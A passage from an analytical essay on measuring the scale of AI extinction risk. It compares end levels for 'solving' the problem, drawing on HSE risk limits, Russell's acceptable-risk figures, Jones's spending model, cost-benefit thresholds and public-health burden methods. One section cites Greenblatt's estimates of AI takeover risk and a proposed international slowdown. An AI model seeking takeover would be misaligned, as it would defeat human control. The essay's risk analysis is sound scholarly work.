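These figures are for one person's risk of death. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 1% over a century, but tolerating that risk for one person doesn't imply tolerating a 1% chance that everyone dies together. HSE has a separate limit for accidents with many victims. It considers an industrial accident that kills 50 people or more intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, extends this limit to other death tolls by assuming that the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. For eight billion deaths, this gives a limit of one in 800 billion a year, which is 80 million times stricter than the limit for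 a single member of the public. HSE never proposed such a use and restricts the original criterion to major industrial installations, but the calculation shows how much the limit depends on whether the assessor considers each person's risk separately or all the deaths together.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has proposed an acceptable level of extinction risk. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his December 2025 testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Russell wanted confidence that the risk from AI is "comparable or better than the background risk that we face from asteroids", and thought humanity would accept a risk close to 1 in 100 million a year.

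In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell puts the acceptable chance of extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year, because extinction should be much less likely than a nuclear meltdown, for which one in ten million a year might be acceptable. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports the meltdown figure as one in a million, so the comparison is less precise than the round numbers suggest. Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. The running example gives the same ratios, because its risk of 10% a century is roughly 0.1% a year.

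Russell's standard uses a natural rate only as a benchmark. The natural rate of AI catastrophe is zero, and the rate for asteroids is relevant to AI only if people decide they can accept a risk of that size.

The European Union's rules contain no comparable number. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (July 2025), covers the most advanced general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must describe and justify their criteria for accepting a risk, estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale harm, include a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable.

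An assessor still cannot take an end level from the code. A company may express its estimate as a word such as "moderate", and its criteria are usually based on tiers of model capability instead of probabilities of harm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. But companies must set their criteria in advance, which makes it harder to relax them when a release is due.

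Separate decisions by several companies can also add up to a risk that none of them would have accepted alone. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. If 15 companies each accepted a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and the chances were independent, the total chance of a catastrophe would be about 1.5%.

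### What an accepted risk still costs

People who accept a risk still bear its expected harm. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. A society that accepts a 0.1% risk of extinction therefore accepts an expected loss of over eight million lives, before counting anyone not yet born. An assessor who sets the end level at 0.1% does not count the benefit of preventing that loss.

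When HSE calls a risk tolerable, it means that people put up with the risk in return for jobs, cheaper goods or a water supply, and that someone keeps looking for ways to reduce it. Even for broadly acceptable risks, HSE told its inspectors that companies should at least consider obvious and cheap precautions, which would be pointless if the remaining risk did no harm.

Setting an accepted level of risk therefore means judging whether more safety is worth its cost. That cost matters a great deal to a funder, but it belongs under solvability. An assessor counts the same difficulty twice if they lower the scale of AI risk because the last 1% would be expensive to remove, and then also mark the problem down for being hard to finish.

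Accepted levels of risk also change with public opinion. HSE acknowledges that the risks people tolerate may differ between societies, and between peace and war. If the public became used to AI and the accepted level of risk rose from 0.1% to 1%, the scale of the running example would fall from 9.9 units to 9, even though AI would be just as dangerous.

An accepted level of risk provides a target. A government can refuse to license a system until its developer shows that the risk is below 1 in 100 million a year, whereas nobody could show that it is zero. That is a good reason to use such a number when deciding whether to release a system, but it only weakly justifies leaving out the remaining risk when measuring the size of the problem.

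### When the end level changes the scale

The omission is usually tiny for AI. The table applies several end levels to the running example and to a much smaller risk, an asteroid impact that ends humanity, with 100 units at stake in both cases.

| End level, per century | Roughly, per year | A standard at this level | Scale of AI risk (starting at 10%) | Scale of asteroid risk (starting at 0.0001%) |
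|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Elimination | 10 | 0.0001 |
| 0.00001% | 1 in a billion | Russell's stricter figure | 9.99999 | 0.00009 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 100 million | Russell's looser figure | 9.9999 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 1 in a million | HSE's "broadly acceptable", for one person | 9.99 | Already below the end level |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | None of those above | 9.9 | Already below the end level |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | HSE's limit for one member of the public | 9 | Already below the end level |

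Measuring down to an end level e instead of zero removes a fraction e/p of the scale, where p is the starting risk, so the choice matters only when the background rate is a large share of the starting risk. The loosest end level in the table is 100,000 times the strictest positive one, but using it removes only a tenth of AI's scale. That lowers AI's score by less than 0.1 of a point on 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scoring. The end level would have to be 68% of the starting risk, or 6.8% in this example, to lower the score by one full point.

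The asteroid figures are different because the starting risk is so small. It is a round number, equivalent to one impact with no survivors every 100 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list estimates of one impact by an asteroid at least a kilometre wide every 500,000 years and one by an asteroid at least five kilometres wide every six million years, but many of these impacts would leave survivors. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago was about ten kilometres wide. According to *Extinction of the human species*, researchers think a similar impact would threaten human extinction, although some expect part of the population would survive.

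Asteroid risk has a scale of zero if the accepted level is one in 100 million a year. With an end level of 0.01% a century, the formula gives a negative scale, which the assessor has to replace with zero. Using the natural rate as the end level also gives zero, however often asteroids strike, because the whole risk is natural. Yet 80,000 Hours awards 4 points for scale to identifying all risky asteroids, which makes sense only if a natural risk can be worth reducing. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues likewise write that work against natural extinction risks may still be cost-effective, depending on how much value people place on future generations.

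## Solved as removing only the reducible part

The remaining definition of "solved" leaves out only the risk that nobody could remove, whereas measuring from a background rate can leave out removable risk because people regard it as normal.

If φ is the reducible share of the starting risk p, the end level is (1 − φ) × p and scale is φ × p × V. In the running example, a φ of 0.5 gives an end level of 5% and a scale of 5 units, and a φ of 0.2 gives an end level of 8% and a scale of 2 units. On 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scoring, these scales are 0.6 and 1.4 points lower than the scale with an end level of zero.

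The appeal of this definition is clearest when nothing can be done about a problem. Suppose physicists discovered a 10% chance that some cosmic event would destroy the Earth this century, and no effort could change it. The event would have the same scale as AI risk in the running example if solving it meant reducing the risk to zero, but a scale of zero if solving it meant removing only the reducible part. The second measure is more useful to a funder who wants to know where money could help.

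### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gave φ a central role. In Jones's model, AI may cause human extinction once, at the end of a period of several years. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and mitigation. Mitigation leaves them less to enjoy now but makes them likelier to be alive afterwards. The baseline version places no value on future generations. The risk depends on spending as follows:

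δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 · exp(−αNx)

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| δ0 | Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything (the starting risk, p) | 1% |
| φ | Share of that risk that spending could remove | 0.5 |
| x | Amount each person spends over the period | Chosen within the model |
| N | Number of people spending | Set to 1 for convenience |
| α | Effectiveness of total spending, Nx | Calculated from ξ and T |
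| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 0.5 |
| T | Length of the period before the danger arrives | 10 years |

The first term, (1 − φ)δ0, does not contain x, so spending does not change it. The second term starts at φδ0 and shrinks by the same proportion with each equal addition to spending. In the baseline, both terms start at 0.5%. Spending a year's GDP halves the second term and brings the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. Another year's GDP brings it to 0.625%. As spending grows without limit, exp(−αNx) approaches zero and the risk approaches the first term, 0.5%.

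Jones then calculates the value of removing the risk. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives in ten years, so Jones lowers the figure to $7.5 million. After discounting for the delay, that is about 120 times a year's consumption. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth 1% of that, or 1.2 years of consumption. This is also 1.2 years of GDP, because consumption equals GDP in the model. If only half of the risk is removable, people should pay at most 0.6 years of GDP. φ therefore multiplies the value of the work, as it does in the formula for scale.

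Other economists have assumed that money can remove all of the risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate existential risk from AI, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. The same payment would be worth less if it removed only half of the risk.

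Jones solves the model for the share of GDP that people should spend each year. The result varies widely with φ:

| Removable share, φ | Optimal spending, share of GDP per year | Risk left after that spending | Risk left after unlimited spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 0.67% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 20.8% | 0.39% | 0.2% |

Spending nothing is best if ξ × T × WTP is less than 1, where WTP is the willingness to pay just calculated. In the baseline, this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls to 0.6 if φ is five times smaller, or to 0.3 if the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

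Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the starting risk, φ, ξ, the value of life and the length of the period. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the runs. These figures depend on an assumption about φ that is not based on any measurement. Jones drew φ evenly from 0 to 1, so a removable share of 5% was as likely in the simulations as one of 50% or 95%.

Jones has since published the paper as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The chapter's abstract has the same figures but places the danger within "the next decade or two" instead of within a decade. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school in January, still reported average spending slightly above 8% of GDP and no spending in about a third of the simulations.

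The percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. Removing all of it is worth 0.6 years of GDP, so removing half is worth 0.3, much less than it costs. Yet the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP for ten years, about 1.6 years of GDP in total, for a reduction worth 0.4 years. The likely cause is a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of income over the whole ten-year period, which makes mitigation seem ten times cheaper than it is. With matching units, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing, and the best choice in the baseline is to spend nothing.

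Spending on AI risk could still be worthwhile. Jones chose a cautious starting risk of 1%, but cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% or 10%. At 5%, ξ × WTP is 1.5 if half of the risk is removable and 0.6 if a fifth is. Even with the units corrected, whether any spending is worthwhile can depend on φ.

### How much can go, and how fast

φ is the share of the risk that effort could ever remove, and ξ is how quickly money removes that share. They are easy to confuse because a low value of either makes a problem sound hard. The table applies Jones's formula to two versions of the running example, each starting at 10%.

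| Years of GDP spent | Risk if φ = 0.2 and ξ = 0.8 | Risk if φ = 0.8 and ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 8.08% | 7.12% |
| 5 | 8.001% | 4.62% |
| No limit | 8% | 2% |

The first year's GDP buys the same reduction in both cases, although the scale is 2 units in one and 8 in the other. The difference in scale would be of little use to someone deciding whether to start work, but it would help a lot in deciding whether to build a field that will last for decades.

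### Reducible by whom, and by when

The table assumes that somebody can spend several years of the economy's output. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) notes that Jones does not say who that would be. National governments are the obvious candidates, but a country that lowers the risk of extinction lowers it for everyone, so other countries may let it pay alone. If the United States slowed its own AI development, some other countries might even speed theirs up to gain the economic benefits.

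AI companies have a similar problem, which Jones described to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma in which each company reasons that slowing down alone would change little. Suppose that ten companies could each build the same dangerous system, and one of them will certainly build it unless all ten stop. All ten together can remove the whole risk even though no company can remove any of it alone, so the joint φ is not the sum of the individual ones.

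So φ has no single value until the assessor says whose effort counts. With made-up but plausible figures for the running example:

| Whose effort counts | Lowest risk they could reach | φ | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor | 9.99% | 0.001 | 0.01 units |
| One government | 8% | 0.2 | 2 units |
| All of humanity, acting together | 1% | 0.9 | 9 units |

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt gives estimates that differ by nearly as much. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent it, and at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of extensive safety work. Moving from the first situation to the second would remove 91% of the risk. A leading company acting alone could use only its lead over competitors for safety work, and Greenblatt estimates that lead at two to nine months.

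*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes what such cooperation might involve, based on a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States and China would control the supply of new AI chips and move existing ones into data centres that both countries could inspect. The group estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In the mid-2030s the two countries would stop advancing AI once it was about as capable as the best human minds, then spend roughly ten years using those systems to work on alignment.

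However, more time is not always safer. The agreement might collapse, or one side might use its hidden chips to build a dangerous system in secret. People would also remain exposed to nuclear war and pandemics that advanced AI might help them prevent. The right time to end the delay depends on how fast AI risk is falling and these other risks are rising. If other dangers add 0.05 percentage points of risk a year, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers AI risk by more than that. This could stop being true while AI is still the biggest danger, before the point where *Introducing Plan A* suggests the falling and rising risks "meet in the middle".

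New technology can also raise φ. Nobody had shown that deflection worked until a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022. Chevalier thinks the chance of deflecting an asteroid detected years ahead may eventually approach certainty. An assessor who scored asteroid risk in 1950 by what people could then do about it would have given it almost no scale, and might have seen no reason to develop deflection technology.

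When comparing problems, it makes most sense to count what all of humanity could do over the whole period, including by inventing new tools. If scale covers only what one donor can achieve, the assessor has already answered the question that all three factors together are supposed to answer. But counting what all of humanity could do can give a problem a high score because of cooperation that will probably never happen, so the assessor has to allow for that under solvability.

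### Making the world safer or the estimate lower

The starting risk in a scale score is somebody's credence, and new information can lower a credence without making anyone safer. According to Chevalier, the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth peaked at 3% in February 2025. Astronomers later ruled out the danger by learning more about where the asteroid was going, without having moved it.

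Research on AI risk can work the same way. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 19% or 1%, so a well-informed person's credence is 10%. A study then establishes which figure is right. If it is 1%, someone comparing the estimates before and after might conclude that the study solved nine tenths of the problem, though the danger has not changed. If it is 19%, the same person would have to conclude that the study nearly doubled the danger. The average of the two outcomes is still 10%, so nobody should expect such a study to lower their own estimate.

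The study can still be valuable because it helps people decide what to do. Suppose a precaution costs 3 units and halves the risk. Without the study, taking the precaution removes 5 percentage points on average, for a net gain of 2 units. With the study, people can take the precaution only if the risk is 19%, when the net gain is 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 units. The risk is 19% half of the time, so the average net gain is 3.25 units. The study is therefore worth 1.25 units, even though the average risk afterwards is 5.25%, slightly higher than the 5% that would remain if people always took the precaution.

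An assessor estimating φ should therefore count only how much people could lower the chance of catastrophe itself, not the estimate of that chance. Technical research that produces a safer way to build AI counts towards φ if developers use it, while forecasting counts only to the extent that it improves decisions.

The distinction is harder to maintain for people who plan around the worst plausible figure, an approach the economist Danial Lashkari raises as an alternative to Jones's in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Someone who thinks the risk is between 1% and 19% would plan for 19%. A study that narrowed the range to between 1% and 10% would nearly halve the risk they plan for and could save them a lot of unnecessary expense, even though it would not have prevented anything.

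### Whether φ belongs in scale at all

One objection to the reducible reading is that, like an accepted level of risk, it can lead an assessor to count the same difficulty twice. Robert Wiblin warned about this kind of mistake in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* (2016). In Wiblin's example, neglectedness can raise all three scores at once, because a neglected problem is still serious when nobody has dealt with it and still tractable when nobody has tried the best approaches. Wiblin recommended rating each factor while holding the others constant.

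An assessor can avoid double counting here too, by measuring progress against the removable part of the risk. Suppose half of the 10% risk is removable and doubling the effort would lower the risk to 9%. That solves a tenth of the whole risk, or a fifth of the removable part. Multiplying the reducible scale of 5 units by a fifth gives 1 unit, which is correct. Multiplying it by a tenth gives only 0.5 units, because the unremovable half has lowered the answer twice. The objection holds for the second calculation, but that calculation combines two definitions of the problem.

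The mistake is easy to make because someone asked how solvable AI risk is will naturally think about the parts that seem hopeless, even if a colleague has already left them out of the scale score. Measuring from zero is therefore safer when different people score scale and solvability. But funders who rank problems by scale alone cannot count solvability twice, and including φ at least keeps hopeless problems off the top of their list.

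### Whether anyone can estimate φ

A more damaging objection is that nobody knows the value of φ. The closest thing to a measurement may be *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger 2021), by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Bensinger surveyed roughly 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked them how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. He also asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

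To make "too little" concrete, Bensinger suggested comparing with a world where ten thousand top researchers had worked together on safety for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built AI with human-level abilities. The first probability is therefore roughly the risk that such an effort would remove, and the second is roughly the total risk from misaligned AI. The mean answers were about 0.3 and 0.4, and the medians were 0.2 and 0.3. Dividing the first by the second gives a φ of about 0.75 from the means and 0.67 from the medians.

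These ratios are rough. Some respondents gave a higher figure for the first question than for the second, which is impossible if the first risk is part of the second. Answers also varied widely. Someone who answered 0.25 and 0.3 thought the research effort would remove most of the risk, while someone who answered 0.2 and 0.9 thought success would require many kinds of work besides technical research. The survey also dates from May 2021, before ChatGPT, and its respondents may not represent the field.

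The comments are more informative than the averages. One respondent gave three reasons for the gap between their answers of 0.26 and 0.66: developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, safe systems might lose out to more capable ones, and alignment might be impossible. Only the last is irreducible in a strict sense, since laws and agreements could address the others. Another respondent, who answered 0.15 and 0.3, would have made the two answers almost equal if the researchers had built the AI themselves instead of handing over a blueprint, which would raise φ from 0.5 to nearly 1.

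Defenders of the reducible reading can reply that measuring from zero only moves the uncertainty into solvability, which is partly true. But a funder always needs to know what the next step of work will achieve, and not always where progress will end. In the example with two values of φ and ξ, the first year's GDP lowered the risk to 8.4% whether the final level was 8% or 2%. The reducible reading requires a guess about that final level, which may be decades away.

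An assessor can also use an average value of φ. If every φ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 0.5 and the expected scale of the running example is 5 units. But this works only if φ is unrelated to the starting risk, and the two may well be related, because whatever makes AI dangerous could also make it hard to fix. Suppose AI is equally likely to pose an 18% risk of which a fifth is removable or a 2% risk of which four fifths is removable. The average risk is still 10% and the average φ is still 0.5, but the expected scale is only 2.6 units, so multiplying the two averages would give almost twice the correct figure.

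### Reducible at what cost

Some risk can be removed only at a price nobody would want to pay. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a standard cost-benefit test, and no others. This sets another end level for the risk, usually higher than the lowest level people could reach.

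Shulman and Thornley estimate a risk of about 1.85% over a decade that AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate that the United States could lower that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points for less than $400 billion, and consider a reduction of 0.5 points more likely. By these estimates, that spending would remove between 5% and 27% of the risk.

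The cost-benefit test uses the lower figure, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years lowers this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. A measure that achieved the same reduction for $1 trillion would fail the test for the United States alone, but could pass if several countries shared the cost. The end level therefore depends on whose benefits the assessor counts, even when everyone agrees about what is technically possible.

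The running example shows how far this end level can be from the irreducible remainder. Suppose effort could lower the risk from 10% to 5%, and the five successive percentage points cost 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 2.7 and 8.1 units to remove. Removing each point is worth 1 unit, so a government following the cost-benefit rule would remove three and stop at 7%. The scale is then 3 units, compared with 5 for removing everything reducible and 10 for removing the whole risk.

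Someone who cares much more about future generations would remove more of the risk. If each point is worth 10 units instead of 1, all five are worth removing and the scale is 50 units. Making the future ten times as valuable makes the problem almost 17 times as large, because V affects both the value of each point and the number of points that count. Shulman and Thornley expect a government with such priorities to pay for measures like self-sustaining refuges whose residents are cut off from the rest of the world. They think voters would reject the taxes and spending cuts this would require, and that the cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

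Besides costing money, a measure may slow progress in AI. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how AI develops, whereas mitigation in Jones's model has no effect on how fast AI raises incomes. If reducing risk delays new medicines, the calculation should include that delay as well as the money spent.

Cost-benefit analysis is a sensible way to decide when to stop spending on a problem, but using it to measure the problem's scale gives strange results. If a new technique lowered the cost of removing the fourth percentage point from 2.7 units to 0.9, the government would remove that point too, and the scale of AI risk would rise from 3 units to 4. AI would be no more dangerous, but the problem would count as larger only because part of it had become cheaper to solve.

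## How public health chooses the level to compare with

Health researchers face the same choice when they estimate how much illness a risk factor causes. To work out how many deaths are due to smoking or dirty air, they compare the actual world with an imagined one that has less of either, and they have to decide how much less. For tobacco, the obvious comparison is a world where nobody smokes. But zero can't be the comparison for every risk, because living people always have some blood pressure and outdoor air always contains some dust.

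Many of the best-known estimates come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which covers almost every country and is regularly revised. Its early work assessed ten risk factors. Murray and Lopez (1999), in *On the comparable quantification of health risks*, observed that these assessments used different methods and comparison levels, so a larger total for one risk factor did not necessarily mean it did more harm than another.

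### Two burdens and four levels

Murray and Lopez distinguish attributable burden, the illness people would not have today if their past exposure had been lower, from avoidable burden, the illness people will not have in the future if they lower their exposure now. The two can differ a great deal because some harms take decades to appear. A man who gives up smoking today may still develop lung cancer from the cigarettes he smoked in his thirties. That cancer would count towards tobacco's attributable burden but not its avoidable burden, because he quit too late to prevent it.

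A researcher must decide what "lower" means before calculating either quantity. Murray and Lopez identified four possible definitions. The table's first three definitions follow *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* (Prüss-Ustün, Wolf and colleagues, 2019), and the last follows *Societal costs of air pollution-related health hazards*.

| Comparison level | Exposure it assumes |
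|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | The exposure with the lowest risk, whether or not anyone could reach it in practice |
| Plausible minimum | A level that people can imagine reaching, even if they are unlikely to do so soon |
| Feasible minimum | A level that some real population has already reached |
| Cost-effective minimum | The level that would result if people took every existing measure that is cost-effective |

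To turn a comparison level into a number of deaths, researchers use the potential impact fraction, which is the share of the illness that would disappear if exposure fell to that level. Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, give this version for a population divided into exposure groups:

potential impact fraction = (Σ PᵢRRᵢ − Σ P′ᵢRRᵢ) / Σ PᵢRRᵢ

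Pᵢ is the share of people in group i now, and P′ᵢ is the share who would be in it at the comparison level. RRᵢ is the group's relative risk, which is its risk divided by the risk in the reference group, here people with no exposure.

In an invented town of 10,000 people, some heat their homes with smoky stoves. Each year 1% of the people who breathe no smoke die, as do 2% of those who breathe a little and 4% of those who breathe a lot, so the relative risks are 1, 2 and 4. Half of the town now breathes no smoke, 30% a little and 20% a lot. The first sum is (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 4), or 1.9, and the town has 190 deaths a year. If nobody breathed any smoke, the second sum would be 1. The fraction would be 0.9/1.9, or 47%, and smoke would account for 90 of the 190 deaths.

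The other rows of the table use levels the town might choose instead. The feasible minimum is the level in a neighbouring town that has already replaced many of its stoves.

| Comparison level | No smoke | A little | A lot | Potential impact fraction | Deaths due to smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 100% | 0% | 0% | 47% | 90 |
| Plausible minimum | 90% | 10% | 0% | 42% | 80 |
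| Feasible minimum | 70% | 20% | 10% | 21% | 40 |
| Cost-effective minimum | 60% | 25% | 15% | 11% | 20 |

The smoke is equally dangerous in every row. In the terms used for AI risk, the potential impact fraction is (p − e)/p, the relative reduction from the starting risk p to the end level e. Multiplying this fraction by the whole expected loss gives the scale.

### Why the study chose the theoretical minimum

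Murray and Lopez recommended the plausible minimum for future assessments of both burdens, but the Global Burden of Disease study adopted the theoretical minimum instead, and both men followed. Five years after their recommendation, they co-authored *Distribution of Major Health Risks* (Rodgers, Ezzati and colleagues, 2004), which measured 26 risk factors from the theoretical minimum.

Rodgers and colleagues wanted to show what people could gain by reducing every harmful level of exposure, and to show it in the same way for each risk factor. The study's 2015 edition, *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, adds that the theoretical minimum captures the largest attributable burden. Both reasons also support measuring AI risk from zero.

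However, the theoretical minimum is not always zero exposure. Rodgers and colleagues used zero for smoking and most other risk factors, but not where zero is impossible. A person cannot live with no cholesterol or no body mass, and outdoor air always contains some fine particles from deserts, sea spray and wildfires. For these risk factors, they used the lowest levels observed in particular populations or studies. A person also cannot live without blood pressure, and Plass and colleagues give the best level of systolic pressure, the higher number in a reading, as 120 mmHg.

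Those are two different reasons for rejecting zero. A blood pressure of zero would kill the patient, so the level with the least risk is above zero. With particles, the risk may keep falling all the way to zero, but nobody can remove them all from the air. Researchers also know little about what happens at the lowest concentrations, because few people live in air that clean. Some researchers therefore count no deaths below the lowest concentration in their data, while a World Health Organization (WHO) working group recommended counting harm over the whole range.

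The choice of comparison level matters a lot in places with clean air. Plass and colleagues describe a comparison of five risk curves in the Nordic countries, some with thresholds and some without. The estimated deaths due to particles ranged from 1,800 to 18,000. The curves also differed in shape, so thresholds do not explain the whole gap. But the pattern matches the earlier comparison of AI with asteroids, where the end level mattered more for the risk that started smaller.

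A cut-off for what counts as dangerous can hide even more of the harm. Researchers used to divide people into exposed and unexposed at an often arbitrary value, according to *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases*, although the risk from cholesterol and blood pressure changes continuously with no obvious threshold. Rodgers and colleagues found that half of the burden from high blood pressure fell on people with a systolic pressure between 130 and 150 mmHg, and another quarter on people below that range. Doctors commonly used 150 as the threshold for hypertension, so an estimate that covered only people above it would have missed about three quarters of the harm.

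The main complaint about the theoretical minimum is that it is a poor guide to what anyone can achieve. Plass and colleagues call it a "hypothetical ideal world". The 2015 edition attributed 57.8% of all deaths to the risk factors it covered. But in the following edition, *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, Gakidou, Afshin and colleagues (2017) calculated that changes in exposure had lowered deaths by only 9.3% between 2006 and 2016. Some researchers therefore report a second figure. *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*, a study of Nigeria, describes complete elimination as unrealistic and also estimates what the country could gain by reaching a feasible minimum.

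A total is hard to interpret when the comparison level changes from one disease to the next. Prüss-Ustün and colleagues estimated the deaths due to unsafe water, poor sanitation and poor hygiene, and chose the level for each disease based on the available evidence. For diarrhoea they used a plausible minimum, in which everyone filters or boils their water, washes their hands with soap after contact with faeces, and lives where more than three quarters of people have basic sanitation. This gave 829,000 deaths in 2016. For malaria they used a theoretical minimum. For schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, they used a feasible minimum of basic water and sanitation services, which most people in the countries studied already had. The combined total is 1.6 million deaths, and the researchers acknowledge that it mixes levels. These figures are unsuitable for deciding whether malaria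 or schistosomiasis offers more to gain from better water management, because part of the difference comes from the choice of level.

### Alcohol and the safest amount to drink

The comparison level is harder to choose for alcohol than for tobacco because small amounts of alcohol may protect against some illnesses, such as heart disease, while raising the risk of others. Earlier studies had assumed that drinking nothing was safest. *Alcohol use and burden for 195 countries and territories, 1990–2016* (2018), part of the 2016 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, tested this assumption.

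The researchers estimated how the risk of each of 23 illnesses and injuries changes with the amount a person drinks. They then averaged the 23 curves, giving more weight to the conditions responsible for more lost years of healthy life worldwide. The lowest point of the averaged curve was at zero drinks, with an uncertainty range that reached 0.8 standard drinks (8 grams of pure alcohol) a week. Compared with no drinking, alcohol caused 2.8 million deaths in 2016.

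Four years later, the level of drinking with the lowest risk had changed. According to *High alcohol use*, a description of methods from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which produces the study, the 2020 edition calculated a separate minimum for each region, age group and sex, and counted only drinking above it. The study also renamed the risk factor from "alcohol use" to "high alcohol use". In *Population-level risks of alcohol consumption by amount, geography, age, sex, and year*, Bryazka, Reitsma and colleagues (2022) report minimums between zero and 0.6 drinks a day for people aged 15 to 39, depending on the region, and between 0.1 and 1.9 for older people, who are more likely to die of heart disease. They estimate that alcohol caused 1.78 million deaths in 2020.

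Other changes besides the new level may have contributed to the drop of a million deaths. IHME drew new risk curves for some of the most harmful conditions and dropped lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia, after finding too little evidence that alcohol causes them. People also drank less in 2020. *National, regional, and global statistics on alcohol consumption*, which uses WHO data, found that average consumption fell from 5.5 litres of alcohol per adult in 2019 to 4.9 litres in 2020. It attributed 2.6 million deaths to alcohol in 2019. Drinking fell by only about a tenth, which is probably too little to explain the difference between 2.6 million and 1.78 million deaths, so most of that gap probably comes from differences in method.

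IHME gives no separate figure for the effect of each change, and an invented example shows why there may be no single correct one. Suppose 1,000 people drink nothing, 1,000 have one drink a day and 1,000 have three. On the old evidence, the three groups have 10, 11 and 14 deaths a year. On the new evidence, one drink a day is slightly protective, and the figures are 10, 9 and 12.

| Evidence | Deaths due to alcohol, measured from zero | Deaths due to alcohol, counting only drinking above one a day |
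|---|---|---|
| Old | 5 | 3 |
| New | 1 | 3 |

The official total falls from 5 deaths to 3. If we change the level first, we attribute the whole fall of 2 to the new level and none of it to the new evidence. If we change the evidence first, we attribute a fall of 4 to the new evidence and a rise of 2 to the new level.

The second order is closer to what happened, because researchers had no reason to move the level until the evidence about moderate drinking changed. After that, measuring from the lowest point of the combined curve would tend to count more harm than measuring from zero, because the benefits of light drinking would no longer offset the damage from heavy drinking in the total. So the new level may well have raised the total, in which case the new curves lowered it by more than the whole fall. Confirming this would require rerunning the study's model, but it is a good reason not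 to attribute the drop of a million deaths to the new level.

### Air pollution and the part people can remove

Outdoor air pollution is a clearer case, because one study applied several comparison levels to the same model. *Loss of life expectancy from air pollution compared to other risk factors* (Lelieveld, Pozzer and colleagues, 2020) combined a simulation of the world's atmosphere with evidence on how fine particles and ozone affect health. It found that outdoor air pollution shortened the average life by 2.9 years in 2015. The researchers then removed some of the emissions and ran the simulation again.

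Ending all the human-made emissions that people could control would add 1.7 years to the average life, including 1.1 years from ending fossil-fuel emissions. Most of the remaining 1.2 years of lost life are due to desert dust and natural wildfires, which Lelieveld and colleagues consider infeasible to control.

The avoidable share varies widely between regions:

| Region | Years of life lost to air pollution | Years people could regain | Avoidable share |
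|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 3.9 | 3.0 | 77% |
| South Asia | 3.3 | 1.9 | 58% |
| Africa | 3.1 | 0.7 | 23% |
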